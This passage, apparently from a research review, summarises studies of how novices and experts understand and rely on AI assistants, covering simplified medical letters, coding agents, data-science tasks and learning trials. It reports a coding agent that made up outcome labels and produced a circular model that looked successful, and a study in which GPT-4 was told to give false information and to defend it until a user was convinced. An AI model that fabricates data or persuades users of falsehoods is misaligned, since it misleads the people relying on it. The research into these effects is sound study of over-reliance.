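Tests of comprehension give firmer results. For *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (2026), Bert, Rosset and colleagues wrote a mock hospital discharge letter in Italian and had GPT-4 rewrite it to be easier to understand. They asked 341 adults about the diagnosis, treatment, tests and follow-up, and scored the answers out of five.

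| | Median score, original letter | Median score, rewritten letter | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No healthcare background | 1 | 3.5 | 1.67 |
| Healthcare background | 3 | 4 | 0.46 |

People with and without a healthcare background both understood the rewritten letter better, but those without one gained more than three times as much. The two groups differed clearly on the original letter, while the difference that remained with the rewrite was small enough to be chance. In a second study of 791 medical and nursing students, the median score rose from 3 to 4 out of 6, so even readers with some training benefited.

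The rewrite had 365 words, compared with 388 in the original, and the two scored about the same on a standard readability formula. The improvement must have come from things that neither measure captures, such as clearer organization and explanations of terms. However, readers of the rewrite were no better at finding the date of the follow-up appointment.

Bert and colleagues assigned the letters by whether a person's age was odd or even, which is not truly random but is unlikely to matter much. A more serious weakness is that about a quarter of the people who started the first study did not finish the comprehension questions. The rewritten letter's advantage would disappear if everyone who dropped out after reading it would have scored zero and everyone who dropped out after reading the original would have scored five. That is very unlikely, but the dropouts make the exact size of the gain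 uncertain.

A much larger experiment excluded anyone who had studied the subject they would be reading about. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,563 people to read extracts on subjects such as medicine, law and finance, either in the original or as simplified by Google's Gemini. Simplification raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical papers, and it tended to be largest on questions that few people had answered correctly from the original text.

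Readers also became more confident, including in biology and in literature and philosophy, where Guidroz and colleagues do not highlight a gain in scores. Overall, readers still got more than half of the questions wrong. Plainer text can therefore make novices feel more confident about a subject without teaching them much more about it, which is a concern if the text is wrong.

Low literacy may matter more than lack of medical training, but two recent experiments on health texts provide little evidence on this. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that a version simplified by ChatGPT raised average understanding from 5.61 to 5.78 out of 7 among 803 people. They measured participants' health literacy but did not report whether the simplified version helped people with low scores more. The sample was also unusual because over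 90% had at least a bachelor's degree or a health-related qualification, yet nearly three quarters scored below "adequate" on health literacy.

In *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, Seo, Yook and colleagues (2026) tested texts simplified by GPT-4o on 1,000 people with insomnia symptoms or a smoking habit. Participants who read the simplified versions felt they understood more. But the researchers did not test participants' understanding or measure their health literacy, so they could not tell whether the simpler texts helped the people who most needed them.

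### Fitting the length to the user under time pressure

Designers disagree about how long answers for novices should be. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), which describes an assistant that adjusts to its user, recommends short answers without jargon for novices, on the grounds that complex information easily overwhelms them. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead set up a GPT-4o business assistant to give novices longer, plainer answers with step-by-step directions, and experts shorter answers with more jargon.

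They compared this version with the standard assistant in a test of 13 users of the software that the assistant covered. Each person had ten minutes with each version to answer eight questions from a certification exam. On questions where people consulted the assistant, the five novices scored 49.2% with the standard version and 56.0% with longer answers. The four experts' scores rose from 68.3% to 74.2% with shorter answers. Scores for the four people in between, who received a compromise between the two, fell from 56.3% to 51.3%. With so few people, two or three questions could account for any of these changes.

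The time limit seems to have changed what novices wanted. During the exam, participants found the adjusted assistant more mentally demanding, and the increase was larger among non-experts. Li and colleagues attribute this to its longer answers and slower replies. Afterward, four of the novices compared pairs of answers without a time limit. They judged the fuller answer more helpful in 78.6% of the comparisons and easier to understand in 85.7%. These percentages are consistent with 11 and 12 out of 14 comparisons.

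A novice with ten minutes left may therefore be better off with a short answer, even if a longer one would be better with more time. This experiment can't confirm that, because no novice received the short, technical answers written for experts. The researchers showed only that adjusted answers might be better than standard ones, not that the wrong adjustment would do harm.

### How far the results fit the expertise reversal effect

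Four of these experiments show whether fuller guidance was less helpful, or harmful, for people who knew more. They measured different things, so only the direction and rough size of each change can be compared.

| Comparison | Change for people who knew less | Change for people who knew more |
|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues: two-sided explanation instead of a bare answer | +10 points in correct judgments | −18.5 points |
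| Moraru and colleagues: scaffolded instead of standard message | −4 points in repairs | +22 points |
| Bert and colleagues: rewritten instead of original letter | +1.67 out of 5 in comprehension | +0.46 |
| August and colleagues, first experiment: plain instead of technical summary | +1.49 points in ease of reading | No clear change |

Only the science problems produced a full reversal, and only with some kinds of explanation. People who knew the answer did almost as well with a summary of the reasoning (79.2%) as with no explanation (80.0%). In the experiments by Bert and by August, the benefit shrank as knowledge increased but did not turn into harm. This fits a mild version of the effect, but it could also be because people who already understand a text have less room to improve.

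The programming results are the opposite, but the scaffolded messages were a poor test of the theory. The explained wiring diagrams in the classic experiments gave beginners full guidance, while Moraru and colleagues' scaffolded messages left the repair to the user. A novice who received one had more to read and still had to find the solution. According to cognitive load theory, that situation should be the hardest for beginners. The experts could complete the repair from a hint. The one program with a misleading standard message was also hard enough that the experts needed help, and earlier research on teaching found that more guidance can benefit everybody when the material is difficult.

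Knowledgeable readers can also skip redundant text, as some participants in August and colleagues' study may have done when they left sections closed. This saves them effort, but they may miss something they didn't know, such as a limitation of the research.

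## Observations of novices and experts using assistants

Unlike the participants in most of these experiments, people at work or at home choose what to ask, how much of a task to hand over and when to stop checking. Researchers study these choices by watching people do longer tasks and by analyzing records of everyday use.

### A data-science task with a hidden flaw

A professional can be a novice at a particular task. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, cite an analysis by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in which 16.8% of workplace use involved work outside the user's own occupation. They gave the same data-science task to 20 employees of a large technology company: five data scientists, five software engineers, five product managers and five designers. Everyone had 30 minutes and used GitHub Copilot as an agent, so it could carry out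 a series of steps such as writing and running code. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is weaker than the best models of late 2026. Participants thought aloud as they worked.

The company had used this task to hire data scientists, who had several days to complete it without AI. Participants had to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave, using data such as the hours employees spent each week on meetings and email. They had to present it in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and explanation. The data did not record who had left. The instructions stated this and asked participants to deal with it.

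Training a model to predict which employees will leave requires past records of who left and who stayed. Without these records, the agent made the outcomes up. Suppose it labels everyone who works long evenings and attends few meetings as having "left", then trains a model to predict that label from the same figures on evenings and meetings. The model recovers the agent's rule and scores above 90% for accuracy, but it has learned nothing about why real employees leave. The notebook looks successful to anyone who doesn't check where the outcomes came from. The agent made this mistake by default when Ma and colleagues tested the task beforehand by giving it only the instructions.

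A sound notebook would not give the model the figures used to invent the outcomes, or it would use earlier weeks to predict later ones. It would also include a warning that the accuracy score means little until the company adds real records of departures.

Ma and colleagues graded each notebook for completeness (whether it had all the required parts) and validity (whether it handled the missing records and tested the model properly). They scored understanding with five questions, such as what information the model used. Based on 28 self-ratings, they classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices. A quarter of these ratings were about how often participants used AI for a particular skill, so "expertise" here mixes domain expertise with some experience with AI.

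| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the whole analysis and showed example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain what information their model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Submitted a model with the circular flaw | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

Novices' notebooks were on average 14.6% more complete than experts', but novices understood less than half as much of what they had made. The sample is so small that chance could explain the difference in understanding (the reported averages and spreads imply a p-value of about 0.1). Experts' understanding scores also varied widely. No novice scored above 60%, while some experts had the highest scores in the study and three of the eight scored zero.

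Experts' advantage over novices in avoiding the flaw was much smaller than the understanding scores suggest. Among participants who trained a model, four of six experts and seven of nine novices submitted a circular one, and none of those 11 had noticed. Only two participants recognized the problem, both data scientists. GPT-5.6 Terra also sometimes missed the circularity when it drafted grades for the researchers to check, so most of their corrections concerned this item.

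Afterward, five of the 12 novices and three of the eight experts also could not say whether the data recorded who had left, although this was in the instructions.

### Finishing the work and understanding it

The seven participants who understood their work best had notebooks that were 30.4% complete on average, while the other 11 with usable scores averaged 76.1%. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .015). Two designers completed their notebooks but scored zero for understanding. One of them sent only two prompts, first pasting in the instructions and asking for a plan, then asking whether the result met all the requirements. An expert data scientist understood everything he had done but completed only 12.5% of the notebook.

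How people began the task was closely related to how much they finished.

| How participants planned the work | People | Experts among them | Average completeness | Average validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted the instructions into the agent | 9 | 3 | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 1 | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and divided up the task | 5 | 4 | 18% | 65% |

The experts who delegated the whole task showed no better understanding than novices. One assigned it to three subordinate agents, chose not to check their intermediate work, and ran out of time before he could review the result, so his knowledge didn't help him.

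The 30-minute limit may partly explain the trade-off between finishing and understanding, because checking took time away from building. An expert with several days, as the company's job candidates had, could perhaps do both. The scoring may also exaggerate the trade-off. Ma and colleagues tested people only on the stages they had reached, so those who built less had less to explain.

How much an agent delivers at once also seems to matter. A novice engineer said that a lot of code written at once was hard to understand, let alone fix, and that working step by step made it easier to follow. An expert data scientist preferred to start with a simple model for the same reason. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents should work in smaller steps and stop for the user to check, but they did not test this.

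Going slowly was not enough for every novice. One designer spent the session asking the agent about concepts such as right-censoring, which here means not knowing whether people who are still employed will leave later. By the end, the designer had built almost nothing and could not recall the details of the explanations. Someone who lacks the background may need to learn much of the subject before they can supervise the work, and half an hour is too short for that.

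*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which coding agents made people's initial work more accurate but reduced their understanding of it. The agents did not improve accuracy when people had to extend the code. Novices with an agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. People still preferred working with the agents.

A manager who sees only the finished product would therefore have trouble telling who understands it. In Ma and colleagues' study, the novices' notebooks would have looked better at a quick glance. This is a problem even if people's later skills don't suffer, because someone who can't explain an analysis can't defend it or tell when it no longer applies.

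### Checking that misses the error

Two novices did ask for a check. One had several agents criticize each other's work, and the other, the designer who sent two prompts, asked the agent to compare its notebook with the requirements. Both notebooks were complete, but both people missed the circular flaw. The designer had asked whether anything was missing, not whether the contents were correct.

Other participants read the agent's output closely but could not judge it. One designer who kept reading said, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". Another read line by line. Their notebooks both scored 38% for validity, below the novice average.

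Ma and colleagues also had every participant criticize a flawed plan and a flawed notebook without AI. Both concerned a different question, how employees' use of an AI tool related to the way they worked together. The researchers had planted eight defects. Fourteen of the 20 participants noticed that the analysis left out people who had never used the tool, whom any study of who adopts a tool needs for comparison. The text stated this omission openly, so a reader could object to it without looking at any results.

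Nobody, not even the data scientists, caught either of two defects that required comparing a claim with evidence in the same notebook. In one, the text described a cleaning step that the code never performed. In the other, the correlations were about −0.005, which means no relationship, but the written interpretation discussed only what high or negative correlations would mean. Most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment also didn't open their source links, so evidence seems to help little unless something prompts readers to compare it with the claim.

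These failures support a recommendation in *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a study of how experience affects people who write software by describing it to an AI. It argues that education should treat evaluating AI-written code, including testing outputs and challenging assumptions, as a separate skill. The data scientists' results suggest that doing an analysis and auditing one are overlapping but distinct skills.

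### Trust and people's accounts of their own involvement

Before the session, participants rated how much they trusted AI with data-science tasks and how comfortable they were delegating to it. Those who trusted AI more were more confident in their final notebook (a correlation of 0.68), more engaged (0.62) and more satisfied with how they had used AI (0.53). But their notebooks were not clearly more complete or valid.

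Some people relied on AI despite distrusting it. The designer with the lowest trust in the study delegated anyway because she lacked the knowledge to do otherwise, and her notebook was 63% complete. She reported high mental effort and gave the lowest possible rating to her confidence, success and understanding. The students who asked AI for help at 2 AM also thought it was error-prone.

Trust and expertise are hard to separate in this group because they were moderately correlated, at about 0.5, and only one of the eight experts had low trust. Some of the confidence that seems to come with trust may therefore come from knowing more about data science.

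Participants also rated how involved they usually are when working with AI, on a five-point scale from full automation to constant human involvement. Ma and colleagues then rated their actual involvement on the same scale. Novices overstated their involvement by 1.08 points on average, with seven of the 12 overstating it and none understating it. Experts' errors roughly canceled out. Only four of the 20 participants changed their self-rating after the session.

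Novices may have described their habits accurately, because the question was about their normal work and the task was unfamiliar. A designer might supervise AI closely on a design but not know how to do so on a statistical model. This would still be concerning, since people may expect habits from their own field to protect them outside it. People's behavior was also far more informative than their answers. Those who stayed more involved tended to understand more (a correlation of 0.73) and finish less (−0.59).

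### Signs of over-reliance in clicks and keystrokes

If behavior is more informative than self-description, software might be able to detect over-reliance as it happens. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of it in the behavior of 77 people recruited at two universities. Participants worked with GPT-4, a model far behind current ones, which the researchers had instructed to give plausible but false information. A browser extension recorded their scrolling, typing, copying and pasting.

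The study used three kinds of task, each with a 15-minute limit. In one, people ranked items by their importance for surviving on the moon or in a desert, once with the assistant and once without. The assistant's moon ranking moved a box of matches from last place to third and two tanks of oxygen from first to eighth. In another, people summarized a 700-word article on sneezing, and the assistant's version contained 11 planted errors. In the last, they planned a trip to Copenhagen, for which the researchers had prepared 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices.

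For the summary and the trip, Liu and colleagues measured over-reliance by counting the planted errors that ended up in people's work. For the rankings, they compared people's scores with and without the assistant. They then used a program to group similar stretches of behavior, each lasting 10 to 60 seconds, and looked for groups associated with high or low over-reliance.

| Task | More over-reliant people | Less over-reliant people |
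|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the result |
| Article summary | Scrolled quickly to an obvious place and pasted a long passage | Read the task first, then corrected particular words and phrases |
| Survival ranking | Went back to the assistant's list for each item | Read the list, then ranked the items on their own |

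In the ranking task, nine people hesitated for a long time, then wrote and rewrote a question to the assistant. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" This group was among the more over-reliant, because they raised their doubts with the same assistant that had made the error. The researchers had told the assistant to defend its false ranking, and one participant reported that it "convinced me". A better model might have admitted the mistake, but this case shows how a user can notice a problem and still accept the answer.

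The way the researchers counted errors almost guarantees some of these signs. Someone who pastes more of the assistant's text into a travel plan will also paste more of the planted errors, whether or not they read carefully. By this count, rejecting everything the assistant wrote would have looked like good judgment, as it would have in Liao and Sundar's experiment.

Liu and colleagues also gave each task a single score and applied it to every short stretch of behavior within the task. A burst of pasting may therefore count as over-reliant because of a mistake the person made ten minutes later. The researchers acknowledge that hurry or low motivation could produce the same behavior, and that they have too little data to build a reliable detector.

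They suggest that novices are more easily persuaded by fluent answers, but they did not compare novices with experts. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that pasting is not a reliable sign of inexperience, since three of the nine people who pasted in the instructions were experts. A system that estimates expertise from behavior would have to distinguish a novice who can't check an answer from an expert who hasn't bothered to.

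### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which can edit files and run commands. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action unless the user had changed this setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

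Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with about ten sessions behind them did so in 5% of turns, and more experienced people in around 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work between the moment the agent starts and the moment it stops.)

Anthropic explains both increases as a change in how people supervise. People who approve every step can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while people who let the agent run have to stop it partway when it goes wrong. Experience with the tool may also teach people which jobs are safe to hand over and how to spot early signs of trouble. If this explanation is right, people can approve more actions automatically and still supervise carefully, much as the pilots in Lee and See's review may have had good reason to rely on automation more than students did.

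The same figures could have other explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default setting pushed beginners toward approving each step. The beginners and the experienced users may also be partly different kinds of people. The comparison covers only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and the report appeared on February 18, 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent, or often caught it making mistakes, are unlikely to have used it that much.

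Interruptions are also an imperfect sign of vigilance. In a sample that Claude classified, 32% of them supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If that split also holds for experienced users, they added context or corrections in about 3% of turns, but nobody knows how many turns needed them. The interruption rate nearly doubles with experience. Even so, experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says they "don't intervene much more often".

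This pattern may not carry over to other subjects. Programmers can run a program to see whether it works, but in some fields checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. Anthropic expects users in those fields to adopt this kind of supervision more slowly or in a different form. The study also grouped people only by their experience with the tool, so it can't show whether someone who has used the agent hundreds of times but knows little about programming interrupts it at the right moments.

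The product has changed since then. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, since August 2026, an automated check has replaced step-by-step approval as the default on most plans. Users had been approving 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks, so they seem to have examined those plans much more critically than individual commands.

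### Domain expertise in coding sessions

Anthropic's later study *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined domain expertise. A model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, from novice to expert. The same person could therefore receive different ratings for different tasks.

Sessions by apparent novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. Verified success required firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. Novices gave up without any code written in 19% of sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Many of these novices got too little from a capable system, as did the members of the public who left out important symptoms when they consulted a medical assistant.

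Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject may be enough to get most of the benefit. Formal training in programming mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations.

The agent also produced about 3,200 words per prompt for people who seemed to be experts and 600 for those who seemed to be novices. Much of this difference comes from the work they asked for. After adjusting for the type and value of the task, occupation and other factors, Anthropic found that output rose by 13% with each step up the expertise scale. Over the four steps from novice to expert, output therefore rose by about 63%, whereas it rose more than fivefold before the adjustment. The word counts include the agent's work as well as its explanations, so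 they don't show that novices received shorter answers to the same question.

The link between expertise and success may be partly circular, a milder form of the mistake in the employee data. The model rated people as more expert if they gave precise directions, asked for the right things to be verified, or corrected the agent more than it corrected them. Someone who asks for tests is therefore more likely to be rated as expert and also more likely to finish with passing tests, which count as evidence of success. The study also can't show whether anyone used the code afterward, or whether it contained errors the tests missed.

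### Replies above and below the user's level

General chatbots have a wider public than coding agents, which attract people with technical interests. In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) studied 25,033 English conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024, each with at least two exchanges. The most common topics were creative writing and programming, and others included business, biology and mathematics.

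GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, rated the user's expertise in each conversation from the user's messages alone, and the assistant's expertise from the replies alone. It also estimated the user's expertise from the assistant's replies, which indicates the level of expertise the assistant was writing for.

| Level | Users | Assistant's replies | Level at which replies seemed pitched |
|---|---|---|---|
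| Novice | 63.9% | 17.3% | 25.7% |
| Beginner | 12.6% | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| Intermediate | 16.7% | 1.7% | 37.2% |
| Proficient | 5.2% | 34.9% | 21.3% |
| Expert | 1.6% | 42.4% | 1.1% |

Most users looked like novices, while 77% of replies looked proficient or expert. This is unsurprising, since people usually consult someone who knows more than they do. The more relevant comparison, between the first and last columns, shows that the assistant seemed to be writing for someone more knowledgeable than the actual user in 57.4% of conversations, and for someone less knowledgeable in only 4.2%.

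Palta and colleagues then compared these levels with user satisfaction, which a model also inferred from the conversation and scored from −100 to 100. Satisfaction was lower when the user seemed to know more than the assistant, and averaged below zero once the gap reached one level. It was also lower when the replies seemed pitched below the user's level. These effects appeared mainly in complex tasks, such as analyzing or creating something, and hardly at all when people wanted to look up or understand a fact.

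The relationships were weak. The gap between the user's and the assistant's expertise accounted for about 11% of the variation in satisfaction, and the gap between the user's level and the level of the replies accounted for about 3%. So satisfaction must have depended mostly on other things, perhaps including whether the answer worked.

Palta and colleagues found that people at every level, including novices, tended to be more satisfied when the assistant seemed proficient or expert. But when they measured engagement by how many words people typed, novices and beginners typed more when the assistant replied at a novice or beginner level, while proficient and expert users typed more when it replied at a proficient or expert level.

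The researchers suggest that assistants should balance high expertise, which satisfies people, with matching the user's level, which engages them. That advice depends on why users type more, which a word count can't show. A novice might write more because a simple reply makes it easier to join in, or because the reply didn't answer the question and they had to ask again.

The expertise ratings are also doubtful. A specialist who types a short, casual question may look like a novice, and it is unclear what makes someone a novice in creative writing, which made up 27% of the sample. The ratings of the assistant's replies are odd, with many more at novice level than at beginner and intermediate levels combined. When three of the researchers checked the ratings by hand, they found five levels too hard to tell apart, so they used three and agreed with the model at least 70% of the time. The ratings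 are therefore too imprecise to support a claim about what happens when user and assistant differ by one level out of five.

As in Anthropic's study, Palta and colleagues inferred both the cause and the effect from the same text. A user who writes "no, that function doesn't exist" may seem both knowledgeable and dissatisfied. The conversation would then appear to show that experts dislike replies below their level, when the user was actually objecting to an error. They describe their results as correlational and call for experiments that deliberately vary the level of the assistant's replies.

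The largest gap in the evidence on over-reliance is that nobody checked whether the replies were correct or whether users acted on them. A novice who thanked the assistant for a false but expert-sounding answer would count as satisfied. Mathematics and logic was the only subject with negative average satisfaction, at −11. That might be because assistants in 2024 made many mathematical errors, or because people recognize wrong answers more easily in mathematics than in business or biology. If the second explanation is right, satisfaction in other subjects could be high partly because users didn't notice errors.

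## Trials of what users learn when an assistant answers for them

Over-reliance does more lasting damage if the assistant also stops novices from learning enough to catch later mistakes. The data-science novices who couldn't explain their own notebooks had lost understanding within a single task. Learning trials test people without the assistant afterward to see whether the loss carries over to later work. People who had the assistant do the work usually did worse on these tests than people who had worked on the problems themselves. Explanations did not always prevent this, and findings are mixed on whether beginners lose more than others.

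### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could consult an AI assistant that was able to write correct code for both tasks. It ran on GPT-4o, which is much less capable than the models of late 2026. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

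Anthropic, which supported the trial, reports average scores of 50% for people who had used AI and 67% for people who hadn't. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference of either size (p = .01). People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that could easily be due to chance.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which tested the ability to find and diagnose errors. Programmers need this skill to catch an assistant's mistakes. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to debug.

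Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI users and sorted 24 of them by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find or fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
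| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. Getting the code directly did not always prevent learning. Two people who got the code directly and then asked about it had the highest scores, and they took less than five minutes longer than the people who delegated everything.

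Explanations seem to have helped here, but people chose whether to ask for them. Those who did may already have been better or more curious programmers, and Anthropic warns that the patterns don't show cause and effect.

All 52 participants were beginners with Trio. The AI users scored lower on the quiz at every level of general programming experience, but only four participants had three years of experience or less, so the trial can't show whether using AI lowers scores more for beginner programmers. It also can't show how much anyone remembered later, because participants took the quiz straight after the tasks.

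Shen and Tamkin told participants to work as fast as they could and paid everyone $150 regardless of their quiz score. Participants knew a quiz was coming, but these conditions favored finishing over learning, because someone who delegated everything to the assistant earned the same money for less effort.

### Giving up after ten minutes of help

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured whether people kept trying and whether they succeeded. In three randomized experiments, some participants worked on fractions or reading questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while others worked alone. The researchers had given GPT-5 the fraction problems and their solutions in advance, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone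 three more problems, which they could skip.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (307 people) | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed many weak solvers who worked alone but few who had AI, because those with AI could get the answers from it. In the second experiment, they screened people with a short test before the AI appeared, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 16 points to 6. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

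Secret AI use could also have distorted the results. Liu and colleagues could only ask people not to use other AI, and in two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies at least a quarter of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

After the second experiment, 61% of the people with access to AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who had worked alone. Hints therefore seem to have avoided the loss without adding to what people learned.

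However, people chose for themselves how to use the AI. The 37 people who had access but never used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group that had no AI. Neither group had help, so the people who declined it were probably more able or determined to begin with, even though scores on the first test did not clearly differ. Such differences could also explain part of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

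Participants also had little reason to persist, because they knew their pay did not depend on correct answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a task to take, which makes unaided work feel harder. They also worry that students with fewer academic resources are the most vulnerable, but they did not report whether weaker participants lost more. They tested participants only minutes after the help ended, so the results could reflect either a lasting change or a passing reluctance to do fractions by hand.

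### Direct answers, hints and partial answers

A field experiment with about 1,000 high school students gives stronger evidence on hints, because the researchers decided who got them. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues had some students practice math with plain GPT-4, an old model, and others with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the plain version scored 17% lower than students who had practiced without AI. Those who had used the hint version scored about the same as students who had practiced without AI, as with the fractions. Several companies now offer learning modes that similarly aim to build understanding.

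*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 132 adults solved puzzles by putting six objects in order using written clues. For 20 minutes, some could ask a simulated AI to reveal where one object belonged, and others could ask for the positions of three. The AI was always right and never gave a reason. The researchers then removed it and measured how many objects people placed correctly per minute.

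People who had been able to reveal only one object did worse than people without AI, though overall this could be chance (p = .08). The gap was clearest among those who were weaker at the puzzles beforehand. Wu and colleagues think this limited help interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier.

Revealing three objects had no clear effect on average, but it widened the gap between strong and weak solvers. Strong solvers who had used the AI placed 5.19 objects per minute afterward, compared with 4.82 for strong solvers who had not. Weak solvers who had used it placed 2.63, compared with 3.36 for weak solvers who had not. During the 20 minutes, weak solvers asked for help on 37% of the puzzles, compared with 22% for strong solvers, and spent less of their time working alone.

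The same researchers then varied the price of help in a second experiment with 124 people. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) report that people asked for help about twice as often when it cost less, though the evidence for this difference was weak. People who spent a larger share of their time working before they asked for help improved more. After accounting for that share, the researchers found no clear link between the number of requests and improvement. This suggests that a person's own effort matters more than how often they get help, but people who enjoy puzzles might both work longer alone and improve faster.

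### Help on demand in a chess course

Even a full explanation may not help much if people read it instead of trying the problem. Poulidis's *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes a 12-week experiment with more than 200 chess-club students who trained on the same app. When a position contained an especially good move, the app alerted them without revealing it. If they missed the move, the app showed it and explained why it mattered. A randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time, with the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

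Students with the button improved by 30%, and those without it by 64%. The gap remained when the researchers retested them weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*.

Both groups received explanations, so a lack of explanation can't account for the difference. Only students with the button could read about the move without first looking for it themselves. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that the losses came from asking for help with positions that were difficult but within the student's ability. Help with very easy or very hard positions had little effect on learning.

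Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made training less rewarding. Part of the loss may therefore come from less practice. These students asked for help about five times per game in the first week and 11 times in the last, although they understood the drawback. One said, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on".

These students could trust the app's moves, so better-calibrated trust would not have protected them. Their mistake was letting the app do the thinking they had come to practice. They learned less, and because they had no outside task to finish, they gained little from the app's help except easier training games.

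More skilled players also used the button too much. INSEAD Knowledge reports that skill did not protect students, though those who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study lost less. Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers, suggests making learners wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting how many they can request, but the experiment did not test either idea. It also had no group that trained without AI, so it doesn't show that the button was worse than no AI.

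### Chatbot summaries and web search

Many people use an assistant to learn about a subject rather than to solve a problem. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, reports seven experiments on this kind of use, with 10,462 people. In most of the experiments, participants used either a chatbot or a Google search to learn about a topic, such as growing a vegetable garden, then wrote advice to a friend.

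In *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, Melumad (2025) reports that chatbot users put less effort into the advice they wrote, which was shorter and more generic and contained fewer facts. Readers who did not know how the writers had learned about the topic found this advice less helpful.

The difference remained when both groups saw the same facts, so the chatbot's omissions can't fully explain it. Adding links to the chatbot's summary did not help either, because people had little motivation to open them after reading it. Sources helped people judge answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but links won't teach people much if they never read the pages. Melumad attributes the difference to web searchers having to interpret and combine the sources themselves.

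But written advice measures knowledge only indirectly. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that participants' pay did not depend on how good their advice was, so chatbot users may have known more than they bothered to write. Melumad does not say whether beginners lost more than others, and accepts that chatbots are fine for quick factual answers.

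*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found a benefit from AI. The experiment gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Everyone received an introductory text and could search the web, and about half could also use AI, mostly GPT-4o. Each correct answer on the tests earned a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes.

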